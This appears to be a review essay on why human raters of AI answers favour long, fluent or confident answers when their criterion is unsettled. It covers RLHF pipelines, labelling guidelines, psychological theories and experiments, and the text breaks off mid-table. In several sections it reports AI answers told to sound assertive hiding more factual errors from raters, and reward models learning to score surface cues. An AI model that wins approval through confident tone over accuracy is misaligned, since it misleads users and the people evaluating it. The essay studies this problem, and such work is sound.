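# Length, fluency and confidence as stand-ins when raters of AI answers lack a settled criterion

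## How ratings are collected and what can be unsettled about the criterion

Developers train AI chat systems partly on people's choices between answers. A rater reads a request and two AI-written answers, and picks the better one. A computer model learns from many thousands of these picks to predict which answers people choose, and the developer trains the chat system to produce answers that this model scores highly. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, matters most where no machine can check an answer against a known solution, as with advice, explanation and most kinds of writing.

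A *rater* is a person whom a developer pays or invites to judge AI answers. Raters need a *criterion*, a standard for judging one answer better than another, but they often get little more than the word "better" or "helpful". They can see length, headings, fluent wording and a confident tone at a glance, but checking accuracy takes work. Features that a rater can see without checking the content are *surface cues*.

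A criterion is *unsettled* if nobody has stated it, if it combines several standards with no agreed weighting, or if nobody has yet decided what it is. Do raters rely on surface cues when they compare answers? If they do, is an unsettled criterion the cause? And what does the computer model learn from the raters' choices, given that its training data show only which answer won?

### From a choice to a trained system

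Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, use "Is coffee good for you?" as an example of a request that leaves out what a good answer depends on. Suppose an AI system writes two answers to it. One is three sentences long and includes a warning about high blood pressure. The other is ten times as long, has headings, and covers antioxidants and mental alertness. A rater sees them side by side and picks one. The training record holds the question, the winner and the loser, but not the reason for the choice. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) remark in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that even the rater may not know the reason.

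*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the standard outline of how ratings are collected and used. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. To save time, raters ranked between four and nine answers to a request, and each ranking was then split into pairs, six for four answers and thirty-six for nine. These pairs trained a *reward model*, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the model until the answer that raters preferred in each pair tends to get the higher number. The usual formula for linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model.

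Raters are not involved in the next stage. The *policy*, the AI system the developer wants to improve, writes answers to a new set of requests. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty that keeps the policy from changing too much. OpenAI used about 31,000 requests at this stage, none with human labels. Raters therefore can't correct the reward model at this stage if it has learned to score answers higher for having headings.

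The labelling instructions never reach the reward model. They can influence it only through raters' choices, and developers filter those choices first. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) collected three to five ratings for each pair of answers, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the pair if even those three lay far apart. They reasoned that the task must have been too subjective or that some raters had missed something important. This filtering makes sense if disagreement is noise, but if raters disagreed because they had different ideas of a good answer, it removes that disagreement from the data.

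In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the rating procedure assumes that each rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the ratings recovers the truth where raters differ. They accept that the procedure works reasonably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a good answer and a bad one probably meet these conditions. Labelling instructions are largely meant to give raters that shared understanding, so their wording deserves close attention.

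### What the instructions tell raters

For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. The researchers gave them few definitions and largely let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would serve as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. When the researchers later judged a sample of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

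OpenAI wrote fuller instructions, but its raters still had to infer the intentions of users they had never met, and were told to skip a request if the task was very unclear. OpenAI also changed the priorities between training and evaluation. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the comparisons used to train the reward model, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about", as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains. Even in those evaluations, raters could prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more truthful one outside high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

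By 2025 instructions could be many pages long. Wang and colleagues give raters an explicit order of priorities: overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity, with length and complexity as tie-breakers. Within correctness, following the user's instructions comes ahead of factual accuracy. The guidelines also explain how to weigh errors. For a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, raters should prefer an answer that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong to one that gets only the date and city right. Raters may check claims with a search engine but not with AI tools.

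This ranking does not settle the criterion, because its top item, overall helpfulness, is a summary rating that takes in all the other qualities plus "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet". The rater therefore has to put together the most important entry alone. Under the guidelines, length should normally have no direct effect, though between tied answers the rater should lean slightly towards the shorter. Formatting can affect the rating more. A major difference in readability and formatting earns the top grade, "much better", which is also the grade for an entirely correct answer over one with a major mistake.

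The raters' written reasons suggest that they still considered length. About 31% contain a word such as "concise", "longer" or "thorough", compared with 49% that contain a word connected to correctness or completeness. A keyword count does not distinguish complaints about padding from praise for detail.

Other projects deliberately set no fixed weights for the qualities being rated. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 16 people with at least a master's degree compare long research reports for their fit to the request, usefulness, completeness and coherence. They wanted the data to capture how people trade these qualities off. When the qualities favor different reports, however, raters follow an order of priority, with fit to the request first and coherence last. The guidelines warn against rewarding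 length, rich formatting or a large number of citations, and they flag any pair that a rater finishes in under three minutes. Accuracy is not one of the four qualities, and although a filtering step removed reports with evident factual errors before rating, less obvious errors could remain.

*Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, supplements its general standards with guidance on how to balance them for particular prompts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI systems should use what they remember about a person, asks participants which answer they would prefer to receive, without telling them what to base the choice on. Hou and colleagues write that many protocols don't fully specify the criterion, especially when the raters are experts whom the organisers hesitate to instruct. They add that the reward model is then supposed to infer the relevant factors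 from the raters' choices.

A more recent approach replaces the single verdict with a written scoring guide, or rubric. In the template from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a language model breaks each request into separate criteria. A judging model marks each criterion yes, partly or no, and a weighted sum of the marks becomes the training signal. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), Shahriari, Som and Song say that adding up points is the common method, but object that answers with quite different strengths can get the same total.

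Explicit weights in a scoring guide may still leave the criterion unsettled, because it is possible that nobody chose them. Lv and colleagues used their experts' choices to train a model that writes scoring guides. One of its guides, for a report on common network failures, gives clear structure a weight of 5 and incorrect technical explanations a weight of −2. Across roughly 75,000 criteria that the model wrote, no penalty exceeds 2. The worst errors were gone before the experts compared anything, so the model could learn little from their choices about how heavily to penalize an error, and it is doubtful that anybody decided on the weights.

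### Four situations behind one question

A rater may hesitate between the two answers about coffee for quite different reasons. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who have experience of labelling projects. It distinguishes problems that look alike in the finished data, including raters who don't follow instructions, instructions that lack detail, material that contains too little information, and judgements that depend on personal values. Each problem needs a different fix. Similar distinctions apply to comparisons of AI answers, and the coffee question can illustrate four cases.

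**The user has a purpose that the rater does not know.** "Is coffee good for you?" is an *underspecified query* because it omits the purpose, audience or constraints that would show which answer is best. Such queries are common in the question sets that researchers use for testing. If the user has high blood pressure, the long answer about antioxidants and alertness would be unacceptable, as Malaviya and colleagues point out, though it might suit someone else. A better answer exists for this user, but the rater lacks the fact needed to identify it. One more line on the screen ("Do you have hypertension?" "Yes") would supply that fact.

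**Several standards apply and nobody has weighted them.** Instructions may ask raters to reward both clarity and completeness. When a short answer is easier to follow and a long one is more complete, knowing more about the user, such as that they are healthy, curious and in no hurry, may not settle which is better. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls the latitude this gives raters "alignment discretion" and finds it wherever the stated principles conflict or express no preference. In its example, "Take an aspirin" serves the principle of being helpful, while "See a doctor" serves the principle of referring people to experts. A developer can reduce this discretion by ranking the principles, as NVIDIA tried to do. Without a ranking, raters weight the principles themselves when they choose an answer.

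**Nobody has decided what a good answer is.** If a user asks whether coffee is good for you, should an AI system give a verdict at all, or set out the evidence and let people judge? Does the pleasure of drinking it count? The developer may have no policy on this. The user may not know either, since people sometimes send vague requests because they are unsure what they want to find out. The word "helpful" does not settle it, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues observe, one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Some raters may have no opinion and click anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. Until there is a rule, it is hard to say what would make a rater's preference for the long answer mistaken.

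**The standard is clear but checking takes effort.** If the instructions are to choose the more accurate answer, everyone agrees on what "better" means. But one of the two answers may confidently state, with a reference, something false about coffee and blood pressure. Finding out which answer is better could take a quarter of an hour and some medical knowledge, while the confident tone is obvious at once. Anthropic's raters in 2022 faced a mild version of this problem. The researchers had told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them.

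In this last case the criterion is settled, since a rater who falls for the confident falsehood has made an error by a standard that the rater accepts. Confusing this case with the other three would undermine most of the inferences one might draw. More time, better tools or more expertise would help the rater, while a more careful definition of "better" would barely help. An experiment in which people reward confident but wrong answers is therefore evidence about how people rate when checking is difficult. Without some further comparison, it cannot show that a vague criterion leads people to rely on surface cues.

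These cases overlap, and a rater may lack the user's medical history, a weighting and fifteen spare minutes all at once. Agreement between raters does not show which of these is missing. Harvey and colleagues stress that people can agree because they all misread the concept in the same way or share the same faulty assumption. Twenty raters who all prefer the answer with headings would also show high agreement. Wang and colleagues report a high agreement of 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but they calculated it after discarding the ratings and the pairs that disagreed most.

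## Psychological accounts of answering an easier question

Suppose the instructions ask for the more accurate of two answers about coffee, and a rater picks the one with headings. The rater may have judged how professional the answers looked and taken that for a judgement of accuracy, reasoned that careful writers tend to use headings, or had no view and chosen arbitrarily. Psychologists and survey researchers studied all three possibilities long before anyone rated AI answers, mostly using gambles, second-hand goods and opinion polls. Their accounts differ over whether the rater has made a mistake and what would change the choice.

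### Attribute substitution

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, assume that people often answer an easier question in place of a difficult one. A person sets out to judge one property, the *target attribute*, which is hard to assess. A related property, the *heuristic attribute*, comes to mind more readily, and the person's impression of it becomes the answer. For the coffee question, the target attribute might be accuracy and the heuristic attribute how authoritative each answer sounds.

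Kahneman and Frederick also explain why people don't notice that they have answered an easier question. They distinguish quick, intuitive thinking, which produces the easy answer, from slow, deliberate thinking, which could reject it but often doesn't. The term *attribute substitution* covers the whole process, including the failure to notice.

The most direct evidence comes from a 1973 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They wrote a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., describing him as intelligent and orderly but lacking in creativity and sympathy for other people. One group, which never saw the sketch, estimated the share of graduate students in each of nine fields. Their average estimates ranged from 20% for humanities and education to 3% for library science. A second group read the sketch and ranked the fields by how closely Tom W. resembled a typical student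 in each. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying them. The researchers told this group that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom W. was in high school, using personality tests of doubtful validity, so the group had good reason to give the sketch little weight and rank the larger fields as more likely.

The psychology students' average rankings for likelihood had a correlation of 0.98 with the second group's rankings for resemblance, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation with the estimated size of the fields was −0.63, so the students tended to rate smaller fields as more likely. Hardly any of them seem to have reasoned that Tom W. sounds like a librarian but that there are very few librarians.

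These correlations compare averages for nine fields, so they are weak evidence about any one person. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote the sketch to fit the smaller fields, so resemblance and field size favoured different answers. With an ordinary description, answering the easier question would often have led to a sensible answer. The experiment is good evidence that substitution can completely determine a judgement, even among people who know better, but it doesn't show how often substitution makes their judgements less accurate.

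The same design would work for AI answers. One group of raters could judge how authoritative a set of answers sounds, another could judge how accurate the answers are, and fact-checkers could establish their actual accuracy. The fact-checks would serve the same purpose as the field sizes in the Tom W. experiment. Without the fact-checks, a high correlation between the two groups' ratings would prove little, because the authoritative-sounding answers might in fact be more accurate.

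Asking raters to score accuracy separately from helpfulness may not produce separate judgements. In a 2000 study by Melissa Finucane and colleagues, people judging various technologies tended to see low risks where they saw large benefits, and time pressure strengthened the pattern. In reality, technologies with larger benefits usually carry larger risks. Participants seem to have judged both by how much they liked the technology overall. A rater who enjoyed reading an answer could likewise score it higher on every criterion.

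People sometimes notice that they have answered an easier question. They are more likely to notice if something in the task reminds them of the factor they neglected, and less likely if they are short of time or busy with a second task. Even then, they usually correct too little. Higher stakes do not reliably help, since people can spend the extra effort defending a decision they have already made. A bonus for accurate rating might therefore achieve less than an on-screen reminder to check the claim about blood pressure.

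Another well-known example of substitution has a second explanation. Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was near zero when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. On the substitution reading, students who were asked about dating first had their love lives in mind and reported on those when asked about life as a whole. The original paper, *Priming and communication* (1988), also appeals to the norms of conversation, under which listeners use what has already been said to work out what a questioner wants to know. A rater who has just read two pages of guidelines about structure might likewise conclude that "better" means "better structured", and would then be interpreting the request, perhaps correctly, rather than answering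 an easier question. The 0.66 correlation is also a poor guide to the usual size of such effects, because a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi found that earlier questions have only a small influence on reports of well-being.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Information can have little influence on a judgment even when the person can see it. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 116 students imagined that they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary would pay an average of $24 for the smaller, intact one and $20 for the larger, torn one. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger one. The difference between $24 and $20 could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal between seeing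 one dictionary and seeing both was far too large for that.

Hsee's explanation is that most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. *Evaluability* is how easily a person can tell how good a given value is without something to compare it with. When people judge one thing at a time, they give more weight to properties that are high in evaluability and less to those that are low in it.

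Another of Hsee's experiments removed the effect by adding one fact. In it, 202 students priced CD players that differed in capacity (5 or 20 discs) and sound distortion (0.003% or 0.01%). All of them learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw one player would pay more if it held 20 discs, while those who saw both would pay more for the one with less distortion. Hsee told other students that most players on the market range from 0.002% to 0.012%, and these students would pay more for the player with less distortion whether they saw one player or both. Knowing the range changed what they would pay because it let them see that 0.003% was a good figure, even though it gave them no information about how much distortion matters.

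Raters of AI answers usually see two at once, which on this account should help them judge only the properties that a comparison makes clear. A rater may have no idea whether 250 words is long for an answer about coffee, but can see immediately which of two answers is longer. If one answer contains a true claim about blood pressure and the other a false one, a rater without medical knowledge learns at most that the answers disagree. Showing answers in pairs could therefore increase the influence of length on ratings and barely change the influence of accuracy. This goes beyond what Hsee tested, because his participants were given all the relevant figures, and raters have no figure for accuracy.

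When raters see answers one at a time, a long answer with one clumsy paragraph could lose out to a shorter, tidier one. Hsee (1998) found a similar effect with dinnerware. People who saw only one set judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, although the larger set included all 24. The preference reversed when people saw both sets together. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the findings do not settle whether either way of judging is reliable, so comparison may not bring out what people really want.

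### Preferences formed in the act of choosing

The students in the dictionary experiment presumably all wanted more entries and an intact cover. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, instead considers cases in which people have no ranking of the options until somebody asks for one. He thinks preferences are often like pitches to the baseball umpire who says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations are prominent at the time.

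His main evidence is that people reverse their preferences when asked about them in a different way. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Participants chose each bet about equally often. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

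The two bets are worth exactly the same on average, nine chips each:

- safer bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9
- riskier bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) ≈ 13.2 − 4.2 = 9

So the reversal appeared where neither option was plainly better, which is also where an AI rater has the least to go on.

Slovic favours the explanation that each way of asking draws attention to different features. A price is an amount of money, so people who set one start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. When they choose between bets, the chance of winning counts for more. In a later set of bets, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash.

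Economists resisted this finding. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments and ran their own version to discredit it, but still got the reversals. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for inconsistency. A rater comparing advice about coffee seldom has such repetition, feedback or penalties.

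Reversals also occur between choosing and what psychologists call matching, which includes giving scores. In one problem that Slovic describes, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People who choose tend to go by whatever quality seems most important, partly because that is easy to justify. If raters consider accuracy most important, asking them to pick the better answer might give accuracy more weight than asking them for scores, but only when they can tell which answer is more accurate.

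A constructed preference need not be a mistake. Suppose a rater has no view of what makes a good answer about coffee, sees the headings, and decides that organisation is what matters. The rater has not obviously swapped one question for another, because substitution, as usually defined, requires a target question. Construction therefore fits cases with an unsettled criterion more naturally than substitution does, whereas the Tom W. experiment had a clear criterion.

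### Saving effort and having no opinion

Raters may simply find the work tedious. In 1991 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick proposed that some people settle for an adequate answer to a survey question when a good one would take a lot of thought. He called this *satisficing*. They may search their memories half-heartedly or not at all. They may take the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give a whole list of items the same score. Satisficing is more likely when the question is difficult and when the person is less able or less motivated to think about it.

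Applied to AI answers, this describes a rater who could check the claim about blood pressure but doesn't bother. By contrast, the psychology students who ranked Tom W.'s fields may have believed they were doing the task properly. Lv and colleagues flagged comparisons finished in under three minutes, which should catch some hurried raters, but not those who leave the page open while doing something else.

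Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting satisficing by randomising the order of the options. This would reveal a rater who favours whichever answer is on the left, but not one who saves effort by picking the longer answer, because changing the order doesn't change which answer is longer.

An answer may also be a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues hardly correlated. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeated answers as essentially random. People with no view may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results greatly.

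Non-attitudes overlap with constructed preferences, and Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them mainly by what people are judging. If someone gives very different ratings to a routine greeting, there was probably nothing to have a preference about. If the ratings vary for an answer on a contested subject, the person may be weighing real considerations differently each time.

Non-attitudes alone cannot explain a general preference for long or confident answers. If raters with no opinion click at random, they will choose the longer answer about half the time, which adds noise to the data without favouring length. Raters would consistently favour length only if something else influenced their choices, such as a habit of taking the option that looks more substantial, and the explanation would then be satisficing or construction.

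### Inferring quality from visible signs

Under the *lens model*, which dates from the 1950s, the rater may be behaving sensibly, whereas the accounts so far mostly make the rater seem confused, lazy or lacking in convictions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, apply the model to people reading AI answers. Readers cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly, so they infer it from what they can observe, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. A quality may show in several surface cues, each of which may also bear on other qualities.

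In its simplest form the model treats a judgement as a weighted sum:

judgement = w₁ × cue₁ + w₂ × cue₂ + …

Each weight w is how much the rater relies on a cue. Researchers can estimate the weights from many of the rater's judgements of items whose cues vary. *Cue validity* is how well a cue predicts the quality the rater is meant to judge. People judge well when they rely most on the cues with the highest validity.

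Suppose the longer of two answers is the more accurate one in 60% of pairs. A rater who cannot check anything and always picks the longer answer will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so relying on length is sensible. If the longer answer is more accurate in only 45% of some other set of pairs, the same habit is worse than guessing. The validity of a cue depends on the answers and the criterion as well as on the cue, so evidence that raters favour length does not by itself show that they are rating badly.

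Confidence works as a cue because people usually have some idea of how much they know. In most people's experience, a colleague who answers "definitely" is right more often than one who answers "I think so". Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is called the *confidence heuristic*. It works well as long as speakers sound less sure when they know less, but poorly with anyone who sounds certain about everything.

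*Processing fluency*, the ease with which a person takes in a message, can work in a similar way. Chen and colleagues cite research in which it shaped impressions of a message's quality independently of its substance. Relying on fluency is somewhat reasonable too, since people who understand a subject can often explain it clearly, although a false statement can be just as easy to read as a true one.

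People presumably acquired these habits from dealing with other people, who usually need some effort or knowledge to give a long, orderly and assured answer. An AI system can produce one on almost any subject in seconds. A reader who treats polish as a sign of care may therefore be relying on a cue that is much less valid for AI systems than for human writers. In the lens model, this is a mistake about how reliable the cue is, and experience with AI answers could correct it if the reader ever found out which answers were wrong.

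Polish could also be the heuristic attribute in a substitution, so a preference for polished answers fits both accounts. The accounts predict different behavior when a person has reason to distrust the cue, because someone making a sensible inference should then rely on it less. The psychology students knew that Tom W.'s sketch rested on doubtful tests and still ranked the fields almost entirely by resemblance, which is hard to describe as sensible inference. However, the experiment had no group that believed the tests were sound, so it cannot show whether the warning made the students rely on the sketch less.

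Asking raters why they chose an answer will not easily separate the accounts. Chen and colleagues review evidence that the weights people say they give to features only partly match the weights researchers infer from their judgements. A mismatch may mean that people lack insight, that they judge inconsistently, or that the researcher measured the wrong features. In Chen and colleagues' own analysis of ratings by 1,396 people, participants who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more, so people have some idea of how they treat length. However, their reasons for particular choices matched the qualities they perceived in an answer more closely than its measurable features. A rater who writes "it was more factual" may be reporting an honest impression that came from the headings.

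### A study of AI evaluation that suggests substitution

Researchers have begun to use substitution to explain how people evaluate AI systems. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants images of people near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI system's verdict on whether each situation was dangerous. Each verdict came with five more images that the system supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, that suggested the system was relying on the background, which had nothing to do with danger. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how well the system had done its job.

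Participants gave higher ratings when the five images preserved a relevant feature. Ratings averaged 60.1 when the person in every image was about as far from the tracks as in the original, and 48.5 when the distance varied. They averaged 55.0 for repeated backgrounds and 53.6 for varied ones, a difference that could easily be chance, although repetition should have lowered the ratings. Only 5 of the 59 participants favoured varied backgrounds by five points or more, even though an instruction video had warned all of them that too much similarity was a reason to doubt whether the system would cope with new images.

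Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have judged whether features in the images were relevant to danger, instead of whether the system had learned to use them. They would then have ignored the background because it is irrelevant to danger. This is a plausible case of substitution, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and the experiment did not test it. No separate group rated the features' relevance, as the second group in the Tom W. experiment had rated resemblance, and nothing measured whether participants noticed that they had changed the question. Some may have failed to apply the warning. Müller and Klausing also consider that participants may have wanted something in the images to match, or found that a constant background helped them see what else had changed. The study concerned image classification, and the researchers had a definite standard in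 mind, so it has little bearing on what people do when "better" is undefined.

### What each account predicts

A better test would change the task in a way that leads the accounts to predict different results. The accounts were not developed with AI answers in mind, so the predictions below are extrapolations. They concern a rater who has picked the longer or more confident of two answers when the developer cares about accuracy.

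Making facts easier to check would be useful in practice but would do little to distinguish the accounts, because it should help under most of them. Showing a rater the same pair twice can reveal non-attitudes, but a rater who always picks the longer answer will look consistent whatever the reason. Stating the criterion should have the most effect if raters had been making one up. Telling raters that a cue drove their choice comes closest to separating substitution from sensible inference, since only substitution implies a mistake they would want to correct. This test still needs care because, as Chen and colleagues note, people can produce explanations for choices they never made.

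| Account | The instructions state the criterion | Checking becomes cheap | The rater judges the same pair twice | The rater learns that a cue drove the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute substitution | Little change while accuracy stays hard to judge | The cue loses influence, if the rater thinks to check | Same choice, because the same cue comes to mind | Sees a mistake and corrects it, perhaps too little |
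| Evaluability | Little change, unless the instructions also show what a good or bad value looks like | Accuracy gains weight once the rater can interpret the evidence | Same choice in the same format; possible reversal between single and paired viewing | Asks for the information that was missing |
| Constructed preference | Large change, because the criterion supplies something to build on | Change only if checking makes accuracy prominent | Same choice if the wording and format stay the same, less so if they change | May adopt the cue as a reason or drop it |
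| Satisficing | Little change, unless the task also becomes easier or the rater tries harder | Better choices, because they now take less effort | Same choice if the shortcut is length; a switch if it is position and the answers swap sides | Admits to a shortcut, and may repeat it |
| Non-attitude | Change only if the criterion gives the rater something to have a view about | Little change while the rater has no view | Agreement close to chance | Has no stake in the choice; random clicking would show little influence of any cue |
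| Lens model | The rater shifts to cues that predict the stated quality | The rater relies on the check and less on the cue | Mostly the same choice, with some inconsistency | Defends the cue, unless evidence shows that its validity is low |

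## Experiments that change the length or tone of an answer

In ordinary rating data, a long and confident answer may get higher ratings because it is also better. To find out whether length or confidence itself influences raters, researchers have to change only that feature and see whether the ratings change. This is difficult because an answer cut to half its length usually loses information, and an AI system told to sound unsure may stop answering the question.

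### Assertive answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on tone. The first of its two parts examined what goes into an overall score. Raters judged 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, some written by four AI models and the rest existing reference texts for the same tasks. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Including quality checks, there were 4,440 annotations.

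The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less. The scoring group may have cared little about accuracy, or they may not have noticed the errors, since nobody had asked them to check facts. The calculation also counted any error the second group missed as absent, which would make factual errors look less important than they were.

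For the second part, the researchers gave the models instructions that raters could not see. The four instructions were to answer authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the topic very well; to be cautious and uncertain; to use technical language; and to use words suited to a child. This produced 1,500 new texts and 7,200 annotations. As before, one group gave overall scores and another marked errors, while a third rated how assertive and how complex each text was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true number of errors.

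| Hidden instruction | Answers in which raters marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, yet the raters reported errors less than a third as often in the assertive answers. The raters missed errors in every version, and tone was enough to make them report fewer errors in the answers that had more.

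These raters had a definite question, whether the answer was factually incorrect, and were told to use Wikipedia or Google to check. A confident tone can therefore distort people's judgement even when the criterion is settled. Checking took time, and the raters probably had little of it. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings were just over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

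The effort of looking things up cannot be the whole explanation, because raters also missed problems visible on the screen. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, but raters marked it in only 1.2%. For cautious answers, the figures were 4.2% and 2.3%. In the first part, the researchers tested raters' attention by showing some answers next to the wrong request. An answer about sloe gin is no less true under a question about bicycles, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge each kind of error, as people seem to have done in Finucane's study of technologies.

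The researchers' own check is the weakest part of this evidence. If the 300 examples were split evenly among the five versions, there were about 60 of each, and the difference between 24.6% and 12.5% is about seven answers. For repetition, the difference is about four. The researchers also accept that their marks are not strictly unbiased. The raters' figures are based on many more answers, so we can be fairly confident that raters reported fewer errors when the tone was assertive, but less sure exactly how many errors they missed.

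Complex language did not have the same effect as assertive language. Raters marked factual errors about equally often in complex and simple answers, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones. A rater who took technical vocabulary as a sign of accuracy would have been right slightly more often than not in this set, but would have been misled by relying on assertiveness. In the lens model's terms, the two cues differed in validity, although both make a writer sound knowledgeable.

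The evidence is less clear for overall scores, which are closer to what developers use for training, than for error-marking. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and ratings of complexity at 0.53. Assertiveness may have raised the scores, or good answers may have struck people as assertive. The wording of the question makes the second explanation more likely, because it asked how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and raters already think well of an answer they find persuasive.

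The hidden instructions should help settle the direction of causation, since the researchers assigned them before the answers were rated. Assertive answers got slightly higher overall scores, and cautious answers got the lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make answers shorter. One model, asked how to make sloe gin, replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin. A low score for that answer would reflect its failure to answer the question rather than its tone.

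Raters who used a list to mark errors also gave an overall score at the end, and their scores followed the errors more closely than did the scores of people who had never seen the list. The list may have helped them notice mistakes they would have overlooked, or they may have taken it as the standard for a good answer.

### Planted errors and shortened answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in answers instead of searching for them. They took 40 general questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write twelve versions of the answer to each. Some versions were correct. Others contained one minor factual error, several minor errors or several major ones. The rest had the spelling mistakes of an advanced learner of English or the broken grammar of an intermediate one. Each type was written at about 100 words and at about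 50. The researchers read all the answers and edited those that did not fit the intended type.

They paired every version with every other in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. The crowd raters were 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Twenty expert raters judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise was in English and not necessarily in the subject. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also judged the answers.

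Wu and Aji summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system used for ranking chess players. Every version starts at 1000, gains points by winning and loses them by losing. The difference between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that the first version should win, with a tie counting as half a win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

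| Version of the answer | Crowd raters | Expert raters | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Broken grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

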